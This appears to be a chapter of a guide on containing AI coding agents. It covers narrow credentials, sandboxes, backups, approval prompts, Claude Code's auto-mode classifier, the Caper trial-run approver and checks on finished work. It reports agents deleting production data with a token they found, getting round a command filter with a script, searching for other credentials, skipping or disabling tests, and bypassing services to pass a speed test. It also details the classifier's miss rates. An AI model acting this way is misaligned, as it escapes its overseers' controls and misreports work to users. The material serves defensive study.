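If a token permits only one operation, most mistakes just produce an error message. Railway would have refused to delete the volume if Crane's token could only have changed domain names. A short lifetime also helps, but only once the token has expired. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane's work on the domain names, the agent would have found a token that no longer worked.

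Setting up narrow tokens takes some trial and error, because people often can't tell which rights a job needs until something fails. Narrow tokens can also expire in the middle of a long job. People make broad tokens partly to avoid these problems.

Railway still offers tokens that give access to a whole account, but for agents it recommends a separate connection that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can use. This connection's tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user had included that project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

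### A sandbox with the network closed

A sandbox restricts commands even if they find a powerful credential. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the one in Claude Code, which the user has to turn on. The user sets which files and network addresses commands can touch, and the operating system enforces these limits on every shell command and any program that command starts. By default, commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. When a command first needs a new address, Claude Code normally asks the user.

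Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted network access could send private keys to a stranger, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

The sandbox's default file limits mostly restrict writing. The software vendor TrueFoundry notes that Claude Code can read almost the whole system by default, and that its own file tools work outside the sandbox. Anthropic confirms that the sandbox doesn't cover everything in a session. Claude Code can therefore read an access token left in another folder unless the user blocks that folder. Without network access, a shell command can't use the token.

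However, a network filter can't reliably separate safe requests from harmful ones, because it usually checks a request's address and not its purpose. If the staging task at PocketOS required Railway, the user would have had to allow Railway's address, which also accepts requests about production. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents behind a list of 205 allowed domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. The list has no Railway address, so it would have blocked the PocketOS command. But it allows every address ending in amazonaws.com, so it probably would have let Grigorev's `terraform destroy` through. It also includes a GitHub page where anyone can post text, so it wouldn't reliably stop a leak.

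The built-in sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so Windows users need a Linux layer, a container or a virtual machine, each of which is an enclosed system running inside Windows. Other harnesses may offer much less protection. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that their safety controls ranged from essentially none to several layers.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

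A backup should be stored where none of the agent's credentials can delete it. It can keep a loss from being permanent, but it won't prevent an outage. Grigorev's courses were offline for about a day even though AWS had a copy.

In both PocketOS's and Grigorev's cases, the command that deleted the data also removed the backups from the customer's view. The hosting providers recovered the data from copies that the customers hadn't known about or couldn't reach, but nobody should rely on such copies existing.

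Grigorev now exports his database every night to storage that Terraform doesn't manage and that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. Another program builds a new database from the latest automatic backup, checks that it answers a simple query, and then stops it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes a day and shows that a restore works. He has also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS. He acknowledges that a deliberate command could still switch this protection off, and the exports are still in the same AWS account. Sending backups to a second account that never lets the sender delete them would close that gap, but it would require more storage and another login to manage.

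Delaying deletion is an easier way to protect data. Railway now waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume containing data, even when the request comes through the API, and nobody can shorten the wait. It also delays deleting the backups. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days.

The delay has confused people. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a Railway customer reported a fault in August 2026 because the volume was still there after every attempt to delete it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, kept repeating the deletion for the same reason before learning that the first attempt had worked. An agent could make the same mistake and try a more drastic command, so a playbook for this kind of job should mention the delay.

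### One agent's credentials, before and after

Before restricting anything, the user needs to know which credentials the agent can find. This command lists files in the home folder that contain one of four telltale words:

```
$ grep -rliE "token|secret|password|api_key" ~
```

It prints only the names of the files. Many of the results will be harmless, and it will miss a token stored without any such word next to it. For each credential that turns up, the user can then work out the most damaging single command the agent could run with it. The table below shows the answers for the shop from the earlier examples, where the agent has been working under the shop owner's account.

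| Credential | Worst command before | Restriction | Worst command after |
| - | - | - | - |
| The owner's computer account | `rm -rf ~` deletes all the owner's files, including `shop.db` | A separate account with copies of the project and database | `rm -rf ~` deletes the copies |
| Hosting token | One request deletes the live website and its backups | A token for the test project that expires after an hour | One request deletes the test website |
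| Code repository token | `git push --force` overwrites the main version of the code | A rule at the repository that blocks direct changes to the main version | `git push --force` overwrites unfinished work elsewhere |
| Payment service key | A short loop refunds every order | A key for the service's test mode | The same loop refunds invented orders |

Before the restrictions, a command running under the owner's account (the first row) can do everything in the column, because that account can read the files that contain the other three credentials. The new account must therefore have no access to the owner's home folder, or narrowing the other credentials will achieve little.

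The last column still contains some losses. Somebody may care about the unfinished code, and the copied database contains real customers' names and addresses. The shop could replace these with invented ones before handing over the copy, and then the worst command would destroy perhaps an afternoon's work.

### How agents behave when something is blocked

Restrictions also make agents less successful. Davidovich and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk. At the second, it lost only the administrator rights. At the third, it also lost access to all but the 205 allowed domains and could write only to a few folders. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out through ordinary error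 messages.

All twelve combinations solved fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level than at the open one. The losses ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the extra cost from 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 lost the fewest points but had the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost and lost 18 points:

| | Solved, open | Solved, strictest | Cost of 89 tasks, open | Cost, strictest |
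| - | - | - | - | - |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |

Cost per solved task is a fairer comparison. It rose from about $0.63 to $1.85 for Grok 4.5 and from $0.21 to $0.32 for Luna. Luna remained cheaper but left nearly half the tasks unsolved.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. Six required writing to a protected folder, and one needed a file from a blocked site. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without administrator rights and to 65.1% at the strictest level. Most of that drop came from losing administrator rights.

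The damage was also concentrated in tasks whose official solutions no longer worked unchanged when Davidovich and colleagues replayed them under the strictest limits. On these 32 tasks, the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Agents did about as well as before (73.8% against 71.8%) on the 50 tasks where the official solution still worked. A team can do a similar check by running its usual build and tests once in the sandbox, without an agent. If they fail because a program is missing or a site is blocked, installing the program in advance or allowing that site will probably save the agent a good deal of work.

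Agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and the share that produced wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. At the strictest level, about a third of the runs with usable records met at least one block, most often on the network. Runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 refused requests each. In a statistics task, agents that couldn't reach the usual download site tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted source.

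The researchers also read 200 restricted runs of two tasks by Luna in Codex. They attributed 97% of the change in cost to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent couldn't install it normally. Those workarounds were legitimate because they stayed within the limits. But the PocketOS agent also looked for a way around an obstacle, and it found a token. Such persistence is useful in a sandbox, but it becomes dangerous if the sandbox contains a token like that. The study measured how the restrictions changed cost and did not test how well they would hold against an agent that tried to get past them.

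Grigorev repeats a story he saw on Twitter, in which a filter stopped Codex from running `rm -rf`, so it wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead. The story is second-hand, but it shows why limiting what the account can delete is more dependable than banning one command.

It would be sensible to tell the agent about the limits in the instruction file, for example: "Only these three sites are reachable. If you need another, stop and tell me which one and why." Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this, but the help tool Chen and colleagues gave to stuck agents suggests that doing so would reduce wasted effort.

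## Checking a command before its effects become permanent

Many software projects contain a Makefile, a file that stores named lists of commands. Typing `make clean` runs the list called "clean", which by custom deletes whatever the last build produced. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe two projects in which that list differs:

```
project A    clean:  rm -rf build
project B    clean:  rm -rf src .git
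```

In project A, `make clean` removes files that the next build will recreate, but in project B it removes the source code and the `.git` folder that holds the project's history, so version control can't restore the code. If the user asks an agent to clear out the old build files and rebuild, the agent will probably propose `make clean && make` in both projects.

The same command can do different things depending on a file it doesn't mention. An approver is a person, rule or model that decides whether a proposed command may take effect. Approvers differ mainly in how much information they have when they decide.

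### A person at a prompt

The simplest approver is the user, with the harness showing each command and waiting for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that the user then has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which helps little with either judgment. The prompt for `make clean && make` would look the same in both projects.

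Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. To test how well people catch a dangerous command, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a loss of attention known as approval fatigue.

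The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and real users may well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace the prompts with an automatic check. The decline over a session is more convincing because it compares testers under the same conditions.

Users do push back when Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting it 39% of the time. Some may just want a different plan, but the rate suggests that people think harder about one large decision than about many small ones.

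Fatigue also leads people to switch off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, some describing real losses and others demonstrating weaknesses. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports, and uninformative prompts were a factor in 31. One such prompt showed the command `python3 setup.py` but not the contents of the file.

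Users who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Rules that match the text

A harness can also compare each command with a list of patterns, then allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 such rules in Claude Code and about 120 in Codex. Rules are fast, and they work well for a command such as `ls`, which changes nothing. But no list of forbidden commands is complete, and any rule about `make clean` would be wrong in one of the two projects.

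Users add their own rules, often by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. In one test, Codex had to replace a word in a single file, and it proposed a script of several commands and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let it make such replacements in any file without asking. A rule for the exact script would have been of little use, because the agent was unlikely to write the same script again.

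By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules cover every program written in Python or JavaScript, and Anthropic says this is practically the same as allowing everything.

### A model that reads the conversation

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, to decide whether a command can run. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions on every plan have started in this mode since version 2.1.283, so many users now have this check without choosing it.

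Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow rule allows, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about the same text and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user to step in.

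The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, and it generally doesn't receive the output of earlier commands. It is instructed to check whether the user authorized the action, a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't authorize deleting branches on a shared server. In another of Anthropic's examples, which closely resembles the PocketOS loss, an agent fails to log in and starts searching for other credentials. Auto mode is meant to block that search.

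Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine of 52 real out-of-scope actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, so adding the second stage lets more out-of-scope actions through but causes far fewer interruptions.

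In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Most were vague, and every permitted target had forbidden ones close by. For example, the user's job for ticket 4812 was in the same queue as jobs for tickets 4819 and 4827.

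The agent, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of them through (81.0%). Part of the reason is that auto mode doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. But auto mode's classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it evaluated (70.3%), and it blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no check and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

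Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed every task to be hard to judge. A command that cancels a colleague's job can look just like one that cancels the user's own, and the classifier may never receive the list of who owns each job. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts of this kind, such as whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

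Auto mode does much better when the danger is plain from the text. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it allowed.

### A trial run whose effects can be undone

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs a command first and decides afterwards, while its effects can still be undone. The agent works in a container, an enclosed system with its own files and no network. For each shell command, Caper does the following:

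1. It takes a snapshot, a record of the container's state to which it can return.
2. It runs the command once in the container and records which files the command reads or changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It reduces this record to a short report of effects. The report lists lasting changes to files (with the changed lines, if the file is small), attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys.
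4. A separate language model, the approver, receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and passes on the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way.

In project B, the report for `make clean` would show that the command had deleted `src` and `.git`. The approver could block the command after comparing those deletions with the user's request to clear out build files. It needs the request as well as the report, because the same deletions would be fine if the user had asked for them.

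One recorded case resembles the shop's database migration. The user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which did the migration but also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. In Caper's trial run, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because it would probably lose data. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, and the tables survived. The shop's rehearsal script would have caught only missing orders, because its author hadn't thought to count anything else.

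The approver reads a short report because a full record is too long to read at every step. The median record was 62.5 kilobytes, and the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. The approver typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and the snapshot and recording added about half a second when the approver allowed the command. A task cost $0.019 on average, compared with $0.006 without an approver.

### What SABER measures

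Wu and colleagues tested Caper on an existing benchmark and one of their own. The existing benchmark, from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), places agents in 716 small projects with real files and histories. In 289 tasks, someone has planted hostile instructions in the project. The other tasks concern honest mistakes. In 186 of them, the request is reasonable, but the agent can carry it out safely or in a risky way, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 241, something in the project, such as a README or a setting, shows that carrying out the request literally would do harm.

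After each run, fixed rules check for harmful commands and for changes such as mass deletion. A language model can add harms that the rules missed, but it can't remove any that they found. Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent made no progress, so that a model can't appear safe by failing. Among the remaining runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harm of the 13 models, at 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 84.7%.

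The average was 68.3% when the agent had a choice of methods and 82.5% when the project itself contained the warning. Written warnings therefore did little to restrain the agents. Every task contains a hazard, so these rates, like those of Qu and colleagues, don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell, corrected the judging rules, and kept failed runs in the total. One of the original rules, for example, had counted a search for the word "scp" as running the scp program. Their rates are therefore lower and can't be compared with the original ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 79.6% of the runs that Hu and colleagues counted, which is about 69% of all its runs, and in 52.7% of tasks in the new version. Most of the Caper experiments used a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which did harm in 19.7% with no approver.

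### Results, with harmless twins

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, tests the `make clean` problem directly. The user asks for a routine job, such as deploying a project with a given tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The benchmark has 102 such tasks, built from 13 small projects. Each task also has a harmless version, in which only the tool's code is different, so blocking the tool there is always a mistake.

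All figures in this table are shares of tasks:

| Check | SABER: harmed | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Twins blocked |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| No approver | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE (text rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
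| YoloFS (the agent reviews its own changes) | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

With each of three other models that judge the text of a command, harm occurred in between 16.0% and 18.8% of the SABER tasks. Caper's lead over all six systems on SABER is too large to be due to chance.

Auto mode's figures need a caveat because its classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. However, this allowed an unusually direct comparison with Caper, using the same agent and the same model as approver. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with Caper in Claude Code, the agent did harm in 10.0% of the SABER tasks instead of 14.8%. On YoloFS-Ext the difference was much larger, with harm in 6.9% of tasks under Caper and 62.7% under auto mode.

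On SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approver (57.4%). It more often declined the task or stopped to ask before doing any harm (19.1%, up from 9.1%). Wu and colleagues count both kinds of run as safe outcomes, and on that measure Caper scores slightly higher (67.8% against 66.6%). A user who wanted the work done may care more about the drop in completed tasks.

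When the same approver read the whole conversation but no report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it treated almost any tool it couldn't inspect as suspicious. In another version, a model read the tool's code where it could and predicted the effects. Harm fell to 3.9%, slightly below Caper's 7.8%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A cautious approver can therefore prevent most of this damage without a trial run, but only by also stopping most of the harmless work.

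### Why showing the agent its changes did worse

YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, also records what each command does to files. It holds all changes in a separate layer, so the real files don't change until the user reviews and accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the changes and can return to an earlier snapshot. Nobody can undo a leak, so the system asks the user before the agent reads something sensitive.

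Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the other three, it found an innocent explanation for the damage. For example, one script copied the source code to a test area and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected those changes at the end. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for plain Claude Code, and both succeeded nearly every time.

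In the larger test by Wu and colleagues, the agent went back to a snapshot at least once in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It never went back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Undoing usually worked, so the weak point was the decision to undo. The model that had just chosen the command also judged the damage, and it had a ready explanation for what it found.

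The timing of the check also matters. On SABER, YoloFS left slightly more harm than having no approver, which Wu and colleagues attribute to credentials that the agent had already sent. The 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, but their reasoning is sound, because restoring a snapshot can bring back a deleted file but can't take back a password that has been sent.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues left out the user's final review, which is half of its design, and nothing in their version blocked sensitive reads. They also ran YoloFS in Claude Code. The Claude Code version of Caper safely completed 40.2% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 22.5% for YoloFS, which is a smaller lead than the table suggests.

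Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent has to judge a command before its changes are kept. But their experiment changed both the timing and the source of the judgement at once, and also used a different model as the judge. When they gave Caper's reports to a weaker approver, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, about the same as with YoloFS, so some of Caper's advantage may come from a more capable judge.

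### What a rollback can't undo

A snapshot covers only the container. If a command sends an email, charges a card or deletes something at a hosting company, the effect is complete before the approver reads the report. Caper avoids this by closing the network, but then the command fails and the report can show only that it tried to connect. At PocketOS, a trial run with the network open would have deleted the volume. With the network closed, the report would have shown a connection attempt to Railway, but not that the volume belonged to production. Such cases still require narrow credentials and separate backups.

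Caper also checks only shell commands, so it doesn't intervene if the agent overwrites a settings file with the harness's own editor. One trial run may not show what a program will do on another day or with other data, and the approver can misread a correct report.

The evidence has limits. Nearly all the runs used one agent model, and each system attempted each task once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with another model or on a second attempt. Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext themselves, and its harms are file changes, which Caper's report displays best. They also corrected SABER's judge after examining their own runs. With the original judge, Caper's rate rises from 6.7% to 9.0%. That is still the lowest, as the other six range from 16.0% to 23.4%.

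### One thousand commands

On YoloFS-Ext, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of the twins. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful:

```
harmful commands stopped:    10 × 84.3%  =  8.4
harmless commands stopped:  990 ×  1.0%  =  9.9
```

The approver stops about 8 harmful commands and 10 harmless ones, and lets about 2 harmful ones through. Although it rarely blocks a harmless command, more than half of its blocks are mistakes because harmless commands are so much more common. If only one command in 1,000 were harmful, about one block in 13 would be justified.

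The same calculation with auto mode's rates gives very different answers, depending on the test:

| Rates from | Harmful stopped, of 10 | Harmless stopped, of 990 |
| - | - | - |
| Caper, on YoloFS-Ext | 8.4 | 10 |
| Auto mode, on YoloFS-Ext | 0.4 | 39 |
| Auto mode, in the stress test by Ji and colleagues | 1.9 | 196 |
| Auto mode, in Anthropic's own tests | 8.3 | 4 |

Auto mode is good at catching harm in a command's text but bad at catching harm in code that the command starts. An approver's catch rate depends on the kind of harm, so anyone choosing an approver needs to know which kind is more likely in their own work.

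The numbers for Caper assume that 1 in 100 commands is harmful, which is an invented figure. They also treat the two rates as if they applied to every command an agent runs, although both are shares of tasks, each based on one particular command. The 1.0% comes from a single blocked twin out of 102, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.3%, which would mean between 2 and 52 harmless commands stopped per 1,000 commands. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands. Many of those blocks were probably right, since every task there contains a hazard, but the figure suggests that Caper could block more than 18 commands per 1,000.

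When an approver wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually loses only a few seconds, because it receives the reason and tries something else. Letting a harmful command through can be far worse, so an approver that stops ten harmless commands while catching eight harmful ones is still worth using if the harmful ones would do lasting damage.

### Rehearsing a command by hand

A user without such a system can try a doubtful command on a copy of the project. In project B, that would look like this:

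```
$ cp -r shop trial
$ cd trial
$ make clean
rm -rf src .git
$ diff -rq ../shop .
Only in ../shop: .git
Only in ../shop: src
```

The first command copies the project, and `diff` lists the differences between the original and the copy. Here the copy has lost its source code and history, but the original still has both. In project A, `diff` would print only one line, naming `build`. `make` also prints each command it runs, but if one of those commands had started a script, `make` would have printed only the script's name. `diff` would still have shown the loss.

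A script run on the copy can still change the original folder if it contains that folder's full path, and it can still contact a live server. The rehearsal should therefore run in a sandbox with no network access. An agent can make the copy, compare the results, and show the list of differences when it asks for permission. A person who has stopped reading commands might still notice from the list that `src` would disappear.

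## Checking the finished work against the request

An approver can judge every command correctly, and the task may still not be done. When the agent repaired the shop's discount, it edited one line, ran four tests and reported that the calculation was now correct. None of its commands was dangerous, but somebody still had to test its claim that the work was done.

Researchers don't rely on the agent's own assessment of whether it succeeded. Jiang and colleagues sorted 8,135 runs into successes and failures by the verifier's result. In the sandbox experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, even the unrestricted agents handed in a wrong solution about five times as often as they stopped early. Most of them presumably said the wrong solution was finished, although some may have mentioned doubts.

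A user without a verifier can test the claim with evidence that doesn't come from the agent:

- the present state of files and services, such as the price on the live product page
- a comparison with a copy from before the run, which also reveals missing files
- a test that the agent didn't write
- a search for changes that nobody asked for

That search has to go beyond the project's folder. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion, copied on the website frontpage, a programmer describes asking Claude to build a developer tool. The agent searched the computer for projects to test the tool on, then tried to modify them, though they were unrelated to the task. Comparing the tool's own folder before and after the run would not have revealed this.

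### The Gemini CLI loss

The discussion was about a report by Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, who lost a folder of files to Gemini CLI in July 2025. According to Slashdot, he described himself as a "curious product manager" and not a developer. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to a new folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The parts of his report that readers quote give roughly this sequence:

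1. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it decided to try a different approach.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, to make the new folder beside the old one.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move the files there. The two dots stand for the folder one level up.
4. It found that the subfolders were still in the old place and tried to move them one at a time.
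5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. The agent couldn't find the files either, and it wrote that it had lost his data.

The files came from a test folder that Gupta had set up for experiments, so the damage was limited.

The usual explanation is that `mkdir` failed, the agent treated it as a success, and the moves then destroyed the files. On this account, Windows renames a file when it is moved to a folder that doesn't exist. `notes.txt` would become a file named `anuraag_xyz project`, and the next file moved would take the same name and replace it. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* reports this version as an allegation, with all but one of the files lost.

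The evidence for it is thin. The agent itself wrote only that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". Gupta supplied the part about overwriting, and he added that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had written the analysis with AI help. Readers raised several objections:

- If each file had replaced the one before, a single file with the new folder's name should have been left over, and the listing in Gupta's report doesn't contain one.
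- One reader says that Windows refuses to move several files onto one name and stops with an error. Another says that it creates the missing folder. They can't both be right, but neither version destroys any files.
- Windows normally asks before it overwrites a file. It doesn't ask when the command comes from a batch file (a stored list of commands), and the harness may have run the command that way.

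The folder is missing, so it's plausible that `mkdir` failed, and the agent evidently carried on as if the folder existed. But nobody in the discussion confirmed that the command failed. It's also doubtful that the files were overwritten, and they may have disappeared in some other way.

### Checking after each step

One line between `mkdir` and `move` would have exposed a failed `mkdir`:

```
dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
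```

On Windows, `dir` lists a folder's contents, as `ls` does on other systems. The agent can continue if `dir` finds the folder and should stop if it doesn't, in which case every file is still where it was. If the folder did exist and something else went wrong, this check would not have helped, but moving a single file first and running `dir` again would have limited the loss to that file.

The agent also told Gupta that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder, so the harness might have refused to run `dir` on the new folder. That would have been another reason to stop, because an agent shouldn't move a user's only copies to a place where it can't look at them.

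A command can also include its own check. A reader on frontpage showed that with a backslash at the end of the destination, as in `move 1 ..\1\`, Windows treats the destination as a folder. If the folder is missing, Windows reports an error and moves nothing. On Linux and Mac, the shop's agent could write:

```
$ mkdir archive && mv *.csv archive/
```

The `&&` prevents the move if `mkdir` fails, and the slash at the end prevents `mv` from treating `archive` as a new file name.

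Every command also returns an exit status when it ends, a number that is 0 for success. An agent that ignores this number can miss a failure, but a 0 doesn't prove that the command had the intended effect. Readers tried `mv` on Linux with a destination that didn't exist. It gave an error for several files, but it renamed a single file to the destination's name and returned 0, because `mv` is also used to rename files. The `sed` command from the shop also returns 0 when it finds nothing to replace. The contents of the folder or file are better evidence than the exit status.

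Checks matter most just before a step that would do damage if an earlier step had failed. Checking after every command would waste time, since no later step depends on whether an `ls` succeeded. A playbook can specify the checks it needs: "After creating the folder, list it. If it isn't there, stop and move nothing."

### Work that the agent read but never ran

Agents also often skip the final check. In the matched runs that Jiang and colleagues compared, one failure label was "static verification without runtime", meaning that the agent judged its work by reading it without running it. The language model that classified the runs gave this label to 12.5% of runs without any playbook (66 of 528), 11.7% of runs with a skill (62 of 528), and 12.5% of runs in which agents received cleaned records of earlier runs.

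This was the most common kind of failure in all three groups, accounting for about three in ten failures with or without a skill. The true share of runs without a proper test is probably higher. Each run received only one label, and runs that passed were labelled as successes, so these figures leave out agents that skipped the test but passed by luck.

Skills made surprisingly little difference, given that the researchers' template for them had a section on how to confirm that the work had succeeded. Skills did reduce some other failures, such as those in starting background services and keeping them running, which fell from 2.7% to 0.8%. An agent can copy a service's start command from a skill, but an instruction to "verify the result" is less specific, and an agent can report that it has done so after only rereading the code.

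A smaller test suggests that more emphasis on checking might help. It used the 26 tasks where a short plan hadn't helped Gemini CLI. The agent passed 65 of 130 runs without help, and 77 of 130 with a template that stressed the conditions for success, checks along the way and a final check. The difference of 9.2 percentage points could be due to chance. The researchers also drew the template from earlier runs, so it may have contained useful details about the tasks as well as a reminder to test.

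A playbook is less open to interpretation if it gives the exact command and the expected result, such as "Run `pytest`. It must report four passed tests and none skipped." A hook can run the same command whether or not the agent remembers to. The user should still look at the output, because even a real test result can be misleading.

### Passing the test without doing the job

In one SkillsBench task, agents had to speed up a slow web shop. The verifier ran 11 tests. One required the checkout to respond in less than 800 milliseconds, and another required it to keep contacting the outside services on which an order depends. Jiang and colleagues describe three attempts at this task:

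| The agent received | Checkout time | Fast enough | Contacts the services |
| - | - | - | - |
| No help | 7 ms | Yes | No |
| Records of earlier runs | 915 ms | No | Yes |
| A skill | About 710 ms | Yes | Yes |

The agent without help produced by far the fastest checkout because it bypassed the outside services. It passed the other ten tests. If the verifier had measured only speed, it would have counted this run as a success, even though the shop's checkout no longer worked properly.

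The other two agents solved the problem honestly, and the order of their requests explains why only one was fast enough. The checkout needs the user's identity, the shop's settings and the user's profile, and it can't request the profile until it has the identity. The slower version waited for both the identity and the settings before requesting the profile. The faster version requested the profile as soon as the identity arrived:

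```
slower:  max(identity, settings) + profile    =  915 ms
faster:  max(identity + profile, settings)    =  about 710 ms
```

The 800-millisecond limit was therefore achievable without a shortcut.

The test for outside contact isn't perfect either. It apparently inferred contact from the time taken, since its error message was that the checkout was "too fast" and might be bypassing the service. An agent could probably pass it by adding a 700-millisecond pause. A test that counted the requests arriving at the service would be harder to cheat. When writing a test, it helps to think of the easiest way to pass it without doing the work, and then add a test that this shortcut would fail.

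A check that records only response times will miss a page that quickly returns an error. During the run without help, the page that lists products responded in 14 to 18 milliseconds, but with code 500, a server error. The agent noticed the error and set out to fix it.

If the agent can edit the tests, it can also make them easier. One programmer on frontpage complains that Claude disables code to make tests work, or adds markers that tell `pytest` to skip a test or to expect it to fail. Had the agent put a skip marker on the shop's failing discount test, the last line would have been:

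```
3 passed, 1 skipped in 0.02s
```

Nothing in that line counts as a failure, so a user who reads only "passed" would accept the work, even though the discount is still wrong.

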